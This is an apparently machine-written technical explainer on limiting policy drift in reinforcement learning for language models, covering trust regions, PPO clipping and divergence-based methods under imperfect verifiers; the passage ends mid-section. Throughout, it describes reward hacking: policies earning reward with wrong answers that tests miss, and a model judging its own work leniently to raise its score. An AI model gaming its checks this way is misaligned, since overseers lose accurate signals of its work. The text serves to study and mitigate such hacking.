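# Controlling policy drift in reinforcement learning from partly verifiable feedback

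## What is partly verifiable feedback, and what is policy drift?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned from text, mainly to improve how it reasons, writes code and follows instructions. A training run generates far more responses than people could read, so an automatic procedure usually scores them. Such procedures seldom check everything that makes a response good. For example, a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a correct mathematical answer can rest on a faulty argument. Rewarding these responses along with the good ones can make them more common.

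One group of remedies, called conservative methods, leaves the score unchanged and limits how far training can move the model. Some limit how far each update can move the model from the version that generated the data for that update. Others keep the model close to a fixed earlier version throughout training.

### From prompt to update

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, and the policy generates several responses to it. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward. The algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the response did than an average one. It then makes a small change to the model's parameters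 that raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The loop repeats with new responses from the updated policy.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm popular for reasoning tasks, the average is the mean reward of all the responses in the group that the policy wrote for the same prompt, including the one being scored:

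advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes four programs for one prompt and two of them pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the passing programs has a bug that the tests miss, it still gets an advantage of +1, the same as the correct program.

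Two styles of training differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a *learned judge*, a model that developers have trained or prompted to score responses. Lambert gives the example of a short explanation of opportunity cost. Scoring it means weighing clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no definitive answer to compare it with. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a *verifier*, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each response. For example, if the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the policy writes out its working and puts the result in a box. The verifier extracts the boxed result and compares it with 77, without checking the working.

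The boundary between the two is less clear than their names suggest, because many projects now use a language model prompted to answer yes or no as the verifier.

### Feedback that checks only part of the task

Feedback is *partly verifiable* when it checks only some of what makes a response good, makes errors in checking, or checks only some of the responses. Most partly verifiable feedback in practice falls into three cases.

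A verifier may check only part of a task. In Lambert's example, a coding task asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number and tests it at n = 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns n when n is below 2, and 55 otherwise, passes all three tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls a response that satisfies the verifier but fails the intended task an *accepted error*. The *hacked share* is the fraction of accepted responses that are accepted errors.

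They also built a small demonstration. A language model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, so about 98% of the accepted responses were wrong. The set-up encouraged this outcome, because each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, and the model had already trained on demonstrations of which 30% were wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The result is therefore evidence that a model can earn almost full reward while failing nearly all of the task, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Lambert describes models as robust to over-optimization in mathematics and code, and says this is why most projects in those areas don't use a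 learned reward model, but this robustness can hold only to the extent that the tests are thorough.

**A score that mixes checked and judged items.** ByteDance Seed's *StructVRM* (2025) opens with a four-part electrochemistry problem. A rule can compare the two numerical parts with an answer key, but the two open-ended parts need a marker that can understand written answers. In the exam data the team analysed, about 63% of questions could be checked simply, such as multiple choice or a single blank, and about 37% could not. The team trained a model to mark every sub-question against a reference answer, and used the proportion marked correct as the policy's reward. The marking model agreed with human experts 96.83% of the time on a held-out set. That is high, but the experts did not mark answers from a policy that had been trained for weeks to raise its score from the marking model.

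Checklists and rubrics, which list criteria for a good response, extend the idea to tasks without an answer key. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt with three requirements: the response must have exactly three bullet points, mention Paris, and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of the three gets a reward of 2/3. In this system, a language model judges every requirement, even those that a few lines of code could check. Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from when no response is perfect, but it also rewards incomplete work, and a policy can keep meeting only the easy requirements indefinitely.

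**Correctness labels for a sample of responses.** Trustworthy labels sometimes exist but cost too much to obtain for every response. Moya and colleagues model this with audits, which give the true verdict on responses that the verifier has accepted. Their experiments audit all, half or a quarter of the accepted responses. Related work labels a subset of prompts instead. *TraPO* (2025) trains with known answers for a tenth of its data and reports results close to those of full labelling, while *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) focuses on choosing which examples to label. The difference matters for accepted errors because an audit checks whether a particular accepted response is correct, whereas known answers let the trainer score final answers only on the labelled prompts.

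### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can make two kinds of error. The *false acceptance* rate is the probability that it accepts a response, given that the response is wrong. The *false rejection* rate is the probability that it rejects a response, given that the response is right. (Much of the literature calls these errors false positives and false negatives.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence of both. Rule-based checkers tend towards false rejection. They may mark 12/36 as wrong because the key has 1/3, and in one mathematics dataset more than 38% of the responses that such a checker had rejected were correct. Language-model judges tend towards false acceptance. Some accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers when the answer merely began with a promise to solve the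 problem step by step.

During training, false rejection slows the policy's learning by depriving it of useful signal, while false acceptance rewards the wrong behavior. False acceptance matters most for what follows.

The hacked share depends on how often the policy is right as well as on the verifier's false acceptance rate. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 90% of the time, wrong responses make up about 0.6% of what the verifier accepts. If the policy is right 10% of the time, they make up 31%. The false acceptance rate can also change during training. Cai and colleagues assume for their derivations that every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted, but they acknowledge that real verifier errors can depend on content. With a fixed set of tests, a given wrong program either always passes or always fails. Training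 can then shift probability from wrong programs that fail to wrong programs that pass, which raises the false acceptance rate even though the verifier is unchanged.

### Two kinds of drift

*Policy drift* is movement of the policy away from some earlier version of itself, and everything depends on which version.

The *sampling policy* is the version that generated the responses behind an update. It is identical to the policy being trained at the first gradient step on a batch. But generating responses takes a lot of compute, so trainers reuse them; Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. After the first step, the policy has changed but the responses still come from the old version. In large training systems, the two policies can also differ because the software that generates responses may hold slightly older weights than the software that updates them. Algorithms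 compensate by reweighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and a clipping rule limits how far that ratio can push the policy. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) uses "policy drift" to mean this difference between the two policies. It avoids the drift by using each whole batch for only one update, so that the two policies are identical at every step.

The *reference policy* is a frozen earlier version of the model, usually copied just before reinforcement learning began. Drift from it builds up throughout training. A common way to limit this drift is a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes distance from the reference policy. Even if a method removes all drift away from the sampling policy, the model can still end up arbitrarily far from the reference policy, because each round starts where the last one finished.

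The standard GRPO objective contains both a ratio to the sampling policy and a penalty for distance from the reference policy, which is probably one reason people conflate the two.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Two measures of distance recur throughout the literature. The *KL divergence* of a new policy from an old one is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old:

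KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) · ln( new(y) / old(y) )

The sum runs over all possible responses y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same event. For a finite set of responses, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each response.

A policy that can give only two answers to a prompt, A and B, might at first give A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After some training, it might give each with probability 0.5.

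KL(new ‖ old) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51 nats

Total variation = ½ · (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4

KL divergence is not symmetric. The divergence of the old policy from the new is about 0.37 nats, so a careful description always gives the direction. The divergence of the new policy from the old is especially large when the new policy often does something the old policy almost never did, whether that is using a better proof technique or a trick for passing tests. If the old policy had given B a probability of only 0.001, the same move to 0.5 would measure 2.76 nats, while total variation would rise only from 0.4 to about 0.5.

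The two-answer policy also shows why drift per step and total drift must be measured separately. If its probability for one answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in twenty equal steps, each step has a total variation of 0.02 and a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats or less. The twenty divergences sum to roughly 0.02 nats, but the final policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.51 nats, so a limit on the size of each step could still allow large overall drift.

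A language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and small differences between policies accumulate over the hundreds or thousands of tokens in a real response. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting difference in score for an agent that makes a series of decisions and then receives a score between 0 and 1. If the current policy and a frozen one differ by at most ε in total variation at each decision, and L decisions remain, their expected scores differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L. With ε at 0.01 and fifty decisions left, the bound is almost 0.4. The KL divergence over a whole response is simply the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Trainers estimate it from the responses that the policy generates anyway, and according to Lambert's book, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 measure distance from the reference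 policy this way.

### Decision quality and reward hacking

*Decision quality* means how well the policy does on the intended task, as opposed to the reward it receives. In the coding example, it is the probability that a program is correct on every input that matters, including those no test covers. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the measured reward while decision quality falls.

The formal treatment goes back to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training. It calls the pair *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. One example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 and a robot that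 cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although the second does twice as much of what the owner wanted. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. Leaving something out of the reward is therefore harmless in some cases, but it is hard to tell which by inspection.

Two reward functions are hackable if some change in policy would raise one while lowering the other. Reward hacking, as the term is used here, occurs when training makes such a change. Dash and colleagues recorded a clear instance when they used one model as both policy and judge. Its measured reward rose because it became a more lenient judge of its own work. Meanwhile, its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that simple rules can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

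*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a narrower definition, in which reward hacking occurs only when the optimized policy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. That definition excludes a run in which quality rises, peaks and then falls part of the way back. Here, such a run counts from the peak onwards, because a trainer who watched only the reward would have continued past the run's best model.

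Skalse and colleagues also proved a theorem, restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), that a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward is hackable if the available policies include an open set. An open set here means some policy together with all policies sufficiently close to it. A limit on drift shrinks the set of available policies, but even a small neighbourhood of the reference policy contains an open set, so the theorem still applies. The theorem does not bound how much true reward a policy can lose within that neighbourhood, and Skalse and colleagues leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization.

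Conservative updates limit how far the policy moves, which may help protect what the verifier does not check. If the reference policy seldom produces accepted errors, a policy that stays close to it cannot produce very many. However, limiting the size of a change does not determine whether the change is an improvement. In the two-answer example, the policy's probability of choosing A fell from 0.9 to 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. If A is right, decision quality on that prompt fell from 0.9 to 0.5, but if B is right, it rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

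## How do trust regions limit a single update?

A batch of responses comes from the sampling policy, and it becomes a less reliable guide to the current policy with each gradient step the trainer takes on it. A *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the sampling policy for the trainer to accept an update. Trust-region methods don't use the reference policy; they measure distance from the sampling policy and reset that measurement with each new batch.

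### How old data misleads

The theory behind these methods treats a response as a series of decisions. At each decision, the policy is in some *state* and chooses an *action*. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The *return* is the total reward for the whole series. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from that state, assuming the old policy makes the later decisions.

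Reweighting an action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one corrects for the change in how often the policy chooses that action in a given state, but not for the change in how often it reaches that state. Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in a response would correct for both, but this product makes the estimates very noisy, as Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*. Most algorithms therefore reweight each token separately, which leaves some error.

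The error can be large. Suppose a policy can either answer a mathematics prompt directly, which gives the right answer half the time, or start a derivation. The sampling policy starts a derivation in only 1% of its responses, but 90% of its derivations end correctly. Its expected reward is 0.504, so starting a derivation has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.504 = 0.396. Now suppose an update makes the policy start a derivation every time. Because the same parameters control both decisions, the update can also change how derivations end. If it makes them all end wrongly, the expected reward falls by 0.504 to zero.

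In the estimate from the old data, starting derivations adds 0.396. Getting them wrong subtracts 0.9, weighted by 1% because the old policy started derivations in only 1% of responses. The predicted change is therefore a gain of 0.396 − 0.009 = 0.387.

A small step in the same direction avoids this problem. If the share of derivations rises from 1% to 2% and their accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, the gain estimated from the old data is 0.0039, and the true gain is 0.0038. *Safe Policy Iteration* shows more generally that values estimated for one policy are a good guide to another when the two reach similar states, as similar policies do.

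### The performance difference lemma and the surrogate

An exact formula for the effect of an update does exist. The *performance difference lemma*, from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, expresses the new policy's expected return J through the old policy's advantages:

J(new) − J(old) = average over responses from new of Σ γ^t · A_old(state t, action t)

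Here t counts the decisions, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The equation holds because each advantage equals the immediate reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Adding these up along a response cancels the values of all the intermediate states, leaving the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start. In the derivation example, the new policy collects an advantage of 0.396 at the first decision and −0.9 at the second, which gives the correct total of −0.504.

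The difficulty is that the average runs over responses from the new policy, which has not generated any yet. The *surrogate objective* replaces the new policy's states with the old policy's:

L(new) = J(old) + Σ over states of visits_old(state) · Σ over actions of new(action | state) · A_old(state, action)

where visits_old is the discounted number of times the old policy expects to reach the state. The misleading figure of +0.387 came from this formula.

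At the old policy, L and J have the same value and the same slope, so any sufficiently small step that raises L also raises J. The slope alone doesn't determine how small the step must be.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford wanted to fix a problem with greedy updates, which estimate the value of every action and then switch to the apparent best one in every state. If the value estimates are wrong by up to ε, the greedy policy can be worse than the old one by 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, that is 198ε.

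Their method, *conservative policy iteration*, moves only part of the way towards the greedy policy:

new(action | state) = (1 − α) · old(action | state) + α · greedy(action | state)

At each decision, the new policy follows the greedy policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Let G be the average advantage of the greedy policy's choices over the states that the old policy visits. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and the largest possible reward R, Kakade and Langford proved that

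J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [ G − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

where ε is the largest expected advantage, positive or negative, of the greedy choice in any state. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α². The square arises because the surrogate correctly accounts for the first decision at which the new policy departs from the old. It goes wrong only when there is a second departure, and the chance of two departures is of the order of α².

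If G is positive, a small enough α therefore always improves the policy. Choosing α = (1 − γ)G/4R guarantees a gain of at least G²/8R. With γ at 0.99, R at 1 and G at 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the new policy would follow the greedy one for about one decision in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

The guarantee covers only mixtures of this form, which are awkward for neural networks because each round adds another policy, and the trainer must keep all of them to run the mixture. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version for function approximators, such as neural networks, yet keeps the guarantee at each step.

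### Trust region policy optimization

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of policies. They replaced α with the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. Since the square of the total variation is never more than the KL divergence, they obtained

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · (largest KL(old ‖ new) in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

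Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The divergence is measured from the old policy to the new one, which is the opposite of the direction commonly used for distance from the reference policy.

When the new policy equals the old one, the divergence is zero and the right-hand side equals J(old). If the trainer finds a policy that raises the right-hand side above J(old), that policy's true return must also be above J(old). Repeating the search gives a sequence of policies whose return never falls, if the advantages are exact.

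Papers on language models still rely on this result. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), for example, cites it to show that raising the surrogate improves the true return as long as the deviation stays under control. The constant C determines how much control that takes. For γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1,

C = 4 × 1 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600

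Suppose an update raises the surrogate by 0.01. The gain exceeds the penalty only if the KL divergence in every state is below 0.01/39,600, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats. An update that small can't change any action's probability by more than about 0.04 percentage points.

Later statements of the bound have smaller constants. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the sharper inequality that squared total variation is at most half the KL divergence. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states the bound with half the original coefficient on total variation. Together these changes lower C to 9,900 and raise the permitted divergence to about 10⁻⁶ nats, which is still tiny.

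Schulman and colleagues noted that the theoretical C makes steps prohibitively small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximizes the surrogate subject to a limit δ on the KL divergence. The limit applies to the average divergence over the states visited, because enforcing it in every state is impractical. For each batch, TRPO approximates the surrogate with a linear function and the divergence with a quadratic one, finds the best direction, and takes the longest step that the approximated limit allows. It then shortens the step until the surrogate has risen and the measured divergence is within δ. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

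The experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. If the largest advantage is 1, this step is about 40,000 times the one in the worked example, and the penalty in the bound is 396. The performance difference lemma already limits the change in return from any update to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so at this step size the bound doesn't exclude any possible change.

The larger steps nevertheless worked well. TRPO solved all four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole and teaching three simple robots to swim, hop and walk. A similar method, with a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed limit, never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. Limiting the largest divergence was feasible only on the pole task, where learning was somewhat slower than with a limit on the average divergence but otherwise similar. The paper claims only that the practical algorithm "tends to give monotonic improvement". The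 experiments were also small. The control results are averages of five runs, with policies of at most about 8,200 parameters. The paper also tested two variants of TRPO on seven Atari games, with policies of 33,500 parameters, but ran each variant only once per game.

A weaker guarantee still holds. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that uses the average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used a bound of this kind to show that the worst possible loss from a trust-region step depends on δ. This guarantee limits how much an update can lower the return, but no longer ensures that the update will raise it.

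Lambert notes that language model training usually sets γ to 1 because the reward applies to the whole response. This makes C infinite. Qi and colleagues derive a replacement in which response length replaces 1/(1 − γ).

### Proximal policy optimization

TRPO's search for a direction takes too much computation for very large models. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) looked for a limit that would work with ordinary gradient steps. They had found that taking repeated steps on one batch without a limit often led to destructively large updates.

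Their algorithm, PPO, works with the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one. For each action in the batch, it maximizes

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − w, 1 + w) · A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − w to 1 + w with the nearer end of the range. The width w is typically 0.2. (Most papers write it as ε, which has nothing to do with the ε in TRPO's constant.) While the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, clipping has no effect. Outside that range, the result depends on the sign of the advantage.

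| | Ratio above 1.2 | Ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | No gradient: the action has already become more likely by the permitted amount | Full gradient: training raises the probability of a good action that has become less likely |
| Negative advantage | Full gradient: training lowers the probability of a bad action that has become more likely | No gradient: the action has already become less likely by the permitted amount |

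The minimum in the formula produces the two full-gradient cases. Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 and its ratio has drifted up to 1.5, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other actions. The unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which still changes with the ratio, so training can bring the ratio back down. The clipped term alone would stay at −1.2 and give no gradient. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried clipping without the minimum and found that it performed extremely badly.

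One variant of PPO uses a penalty instead of clipping. It subtracts β · KL(old ‖ new) from the surrogate and adjusts β after each update. β doubles if the measured divergence was more than 1.5 times a chosen target, and halves if it was less than the target divided by 1.5. The formula resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, but "old" here means the sampling policy, which changes with every batch. *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) warns that constraining an update around a policy other than the sampling policy breaks the improvement guarantee. The method in that paper adds a second trust region around another policy, and needs a specially chosen policy and a separate proof to keep the guarantee.

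Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping scored 0.76 with w at 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best adaptive penalty scored 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. The results strongly support having some limit, but the differences between the limits are small for so few runs.

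The first PPO update on one of these tasks, a hopping robot, moved the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.02, some 80,000 times the distance in the worked example for TRPO. PPO also has a weaker link to the theory. The PPO paper calls the clipped objective a lower bound, but it is a lower bound only on the unclipped surrogate, which can itself overestimate the true return. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that many implementations leave out the KL term, and that the improvement guarantee no longer applies without it.

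### What clipping fails to limit

During an update, a probability can change by far more than the 20% that the clipping range suggests. Wang and colleagues recorded probability ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, although the upper end of the range was 1.2.

Clipping removes an action's own gradient once its ratio leaves the range, but all actions share the same parameters, so gradients from similar actions can still push the ratio further out. Momentum, the part of earlier steps that many optimizers carry forward, can do the same. Wang and colleagues proved that a small enough step moves a clipped action's ratio further out whenever the batch's combined gradient points in that direction. This condition held for 25% to 45% of the million samples they checked, depending on the task. Nothing in the clipped objective then brings the ratio back. Yao and colleagues make the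 same criticism of clipping in language models, where a token that has moved too far stops contributing.

Keeping the ratio in range would not be enough either, because it covers only the sampled action. Suppose there are three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave the first at 0.5, cut the second to 0.0001 and raise the third to 0.4999. The ratio for the sampled action is 1, but the KL divergence of the new policy from the old, in TRPO's direction, is about 2.2 nats. As the second probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit. Wang and colleagues proved that the divergence can be unbounded in this way for three or more discrete actions and for continuous ones. A large batch would probably include the second action too, which makes such an extreme case less likely in common states. But a language model chooses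 among many thousands of tokens and rarely sees the same state twice, so most of the tokens it could choose in a given state are never sampled.

Their alternative, Truly PPO, uses the KL divergence instead of the ratio to determine when to intervene. Truly PPO also reverses the incentive when an action's probability has moved too far, so that training moves it back. These changes improved final scores and reduced the data needed on their benchmarks, and they restored a theoretical guarantee of improvement. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, 2023) also obtains such a guarantee, by limiting the largest advantage-weighted ratio, with no explicit limit on divergence. For language models, Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with a mask based on an estimate of the divergence.

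### The guarantee applies to the training reward

In all these results, J is the expected value of whatever reward the trainer supplies, and the advantages come from the same reward. If a verifier gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, J is the acceptance rate, and the theorems hold whether or not the verifier is right.

Suppose 40% of a policy's responses are correct and the verifier accepts all of them, along with another 5% that are wrong. The acceptance rate is 45%. An update then lowers the share of correct responses to 38% and raises the share of accepted errors to 9%. The acceptance rate rises to 47%, so the return has increased, as the guarantee requires, but decision quality has fallen by two percentage points. The hacked share of accepted responses has risen from 11% to 19%.

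More data would not correct a verifier's systematic errors. Trust region theory addresses the error from judging a new policy by an old policy's responses, and a larger batch reduces the random error in the advantages. But a verifier that misses a bug gives the same wrong verdict each time it checks the program, so a larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the wrong advantage.

Clipping limits how much an accepted error can grow within each batch, but not across batches. With w at 0.2, a buggy program that passes its tests can become 20% more likely before its gradient disappears, and the next batch allows another 20% increase. If the policy initially chooses the buggy program with probability 0.01, and each batch raises that probability to the edge of the clipping range, it passes one half after 22 batches. The acceptance rate can rise with every update.

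## Why do trust regions need changing for language models?

In any state, most tokens in a language model's vocabulary have almost no probability. This makes the probability ratio that PPO clips a poor measure of how far the policy has moved from the sampling policy. Responses can also run to thousands of tokens, so small changes at each token can add up.

### What one token's ratio measures

In any one state, the total variation between the sampling policy and the new policy has an exact link to r, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one:

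Total variation = ½ · average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the sampling policy

PPO checks only the token that the sampling policy drew, so its test in effect estimates this average from a single draw. Qi and colleagues argue that one draw gives a poor estimate when the vocabulary is large. Suppose an update raises a rare token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001. The ratio is 100, far outside the clipping range, but only about 0.001 of probability has moved. Suppose that in another state the most likely token falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, which a clipping width of 0.2 allows, although the update has moved 0.19 of probability, almost 200 times as much.

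Rare tokens like this one also cause the noise. The sampling policy draws this token once in 100,000 draws, and |r − 1| is then 99. On all other draws, |r − 1| is about 0.001 if the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion. The average is correct, at about 0.002, but half of it comes from that one draw in 100,000.

Rare tokens appear often enough to matter. Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a probability of 0.01 or less. Qi and colleagues listed the tokens that clipping blocked most often in a training run on mathematics. Many were digits, mathematical symbols and words that structure an argument, such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", but the lists also contain many ordinary words such as "the".

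In a smaller model, removing both clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training reward rise considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the policy later lost most of its variety and its reward fell.

### Limiting the shift in probability

For responses of at most T tokens, Qi and colleagues replace TRPO's improvement bound with:

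J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′ − 2R · T(T − 1) · d²

L′ is the gain that the surrogate predicts from the old responses, R is the largest possible reward, and d is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. If R is 1 and T is 1,000, a predicted gain of 0.01 guarantees a real gain only if d is below about 0.00007.

A companion bound replaces the quadratic penalty with 4R · D, where D is the expected sum of the total variations at each token. It avoids the T² term, so it is tighter for long responses. However, it can never guarantee a gain. Since |r − 1| averages twice the total variation, L′ is at most 2R · D, and subtracting 4R · D leaves zero or less. The bound still limits how much reward an update can lose, but proving that a small enough update is an improvement requires the quadratic version.

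Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's structure but changes the test for dropping a token's gradient. It drops the gradient if the divergence in the token's state is above a threshold δ and the gradient would push the token's ratio further from 1.

Computing the full divergence over the vocabulary at every token would take too much memory. DPPO's simplest approximation, *binary total variation*, treats the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else. The divergence is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability:

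|new(token) − old(token)|

The trainer already has both numbers. With δ at 0.15, DPPO does not change the rare token's gradient and blocks any further fall in the common token's probability. The larger experiments set δ at 0.2, which would allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80.

These thresholds are more than 2,000 times the 0.00007 in the worked example, so the evidence for them is experimental, as it is for TRPO and PPO. Binary total variation is also only a lower bound on the true total variation because, like PPO's ratio, it misses shifts in probability between tokens that the policy did not sample. A more detailed version tracks the 20 most likely tokens individually and would detect shifts among them. In one training run, those 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. But the detailed version performed no better than the binary one, which suggests that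 these missed shifts were not a major problem in those experiments.

When the verifier is incomplete, a looser limit on rare tokens could let errors it accepts become common sooner. PPO's clipping would let the probability of the buggy program described earlier rise from 0.01 to more than one half in 22 batches. If a single token determines whether the policy writes that program, DPPO with δ at 0.15 would allow the same rise in four batches. The learning rate may keep the actual rise much slower, and the DPPO experiments did not measure accepted errors.

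### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large training systems generate responses with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the trainer. Even with identical parameters, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they differ in rounding and implementation. Low-precision arithmetic can widen this gap. A mixture-of-experts design can also widen it, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks and the two programs may choose different ones. Reusing a batch for several gradient steps adds the ordinary drift from stale data.

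Strictly, the sampling policy is the distribution that the inference engine used. Many open-source implementations instead recompute the old probabilities in the trainer and measure the trust region from those. This leaves out the mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer.

To test whether the difference matters, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. Each round used 64 problems, eight responses per problem and four gradient steps.

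Methods without a trust region collapsed as the mismatch grew, despite a very low learning rate. DPPO kept the mismatch low and earned almost full reward, but it also collapsed when it measured from the recomputed probabilities instead of the inference engine's, with nothing else changed. Measuring from the engine's probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which the team estimates takes about a quarter of the training compute.

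A small minority of updates caused most of the instability. Starting from an unstable method, the team blocked only updates from below-average responses where the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These never made up more than about 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them kept training stable. Raising the threshold to 0.8 left training unstable. The team suggests that heavily penalizing a token the model considers likely damages what it has already learned. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. If they are right, false rejections could be especially harmful, because they penalize likely tokens in correct responses.

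Five larger experiments used about 13,000 mathematics problems and models with 8 or 30 billion parameters. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DPPO's accuracy rose faster and finished higher than that of GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, DPPO also beat baselines that used an extra technique to make the trainer use the same subnetworks as the inference engine. These results are good evidence that the form of the step limit affects both stability and accuracy when a rule can check the final answer.

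The team also trained a four-billion-parameter model against a learned judge and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares a model's responses with those of a baseline.

| | Learned judge's reward at step 150 | Learned judge's reward at step 450 | AlpacaEval win rate at step 150, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 59.39% |
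| GRPO | 36.70 | 45.24 | 77.05% |
| DPPO | 51.32 | 70.27 | 80.90% |

Qi and colleagues reported the win rates at step 150 because later versions of the model earned more reward but scored lower on AlpacaEval, a pattern they describe as reward hacking. DPPO raised the judge's score more, and at step 150 some of that improvement carried over to AlpacaEval, but its better step limit did not prevent the later decline.

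### Smooth penalties in place of a cut-off

Like PPO's clipping, DPPO's test cuts off a token's gradient abruptly and does nothing to bring the token back. Yao and colleagues replace the test with a penalty in a method called Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO). For each token, it maximizes

r · A − (|A| / 2δ) · old(token) · (r − 1)²

where A is the advantage. Each token's gradient then has a weight that depends on how far its probability has moved:

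- Moving away from the sampling policy: 1 − |new(token) − old(token)| / δ
- Moving back towards it: 1 + |new(token) − old(token)| / δ

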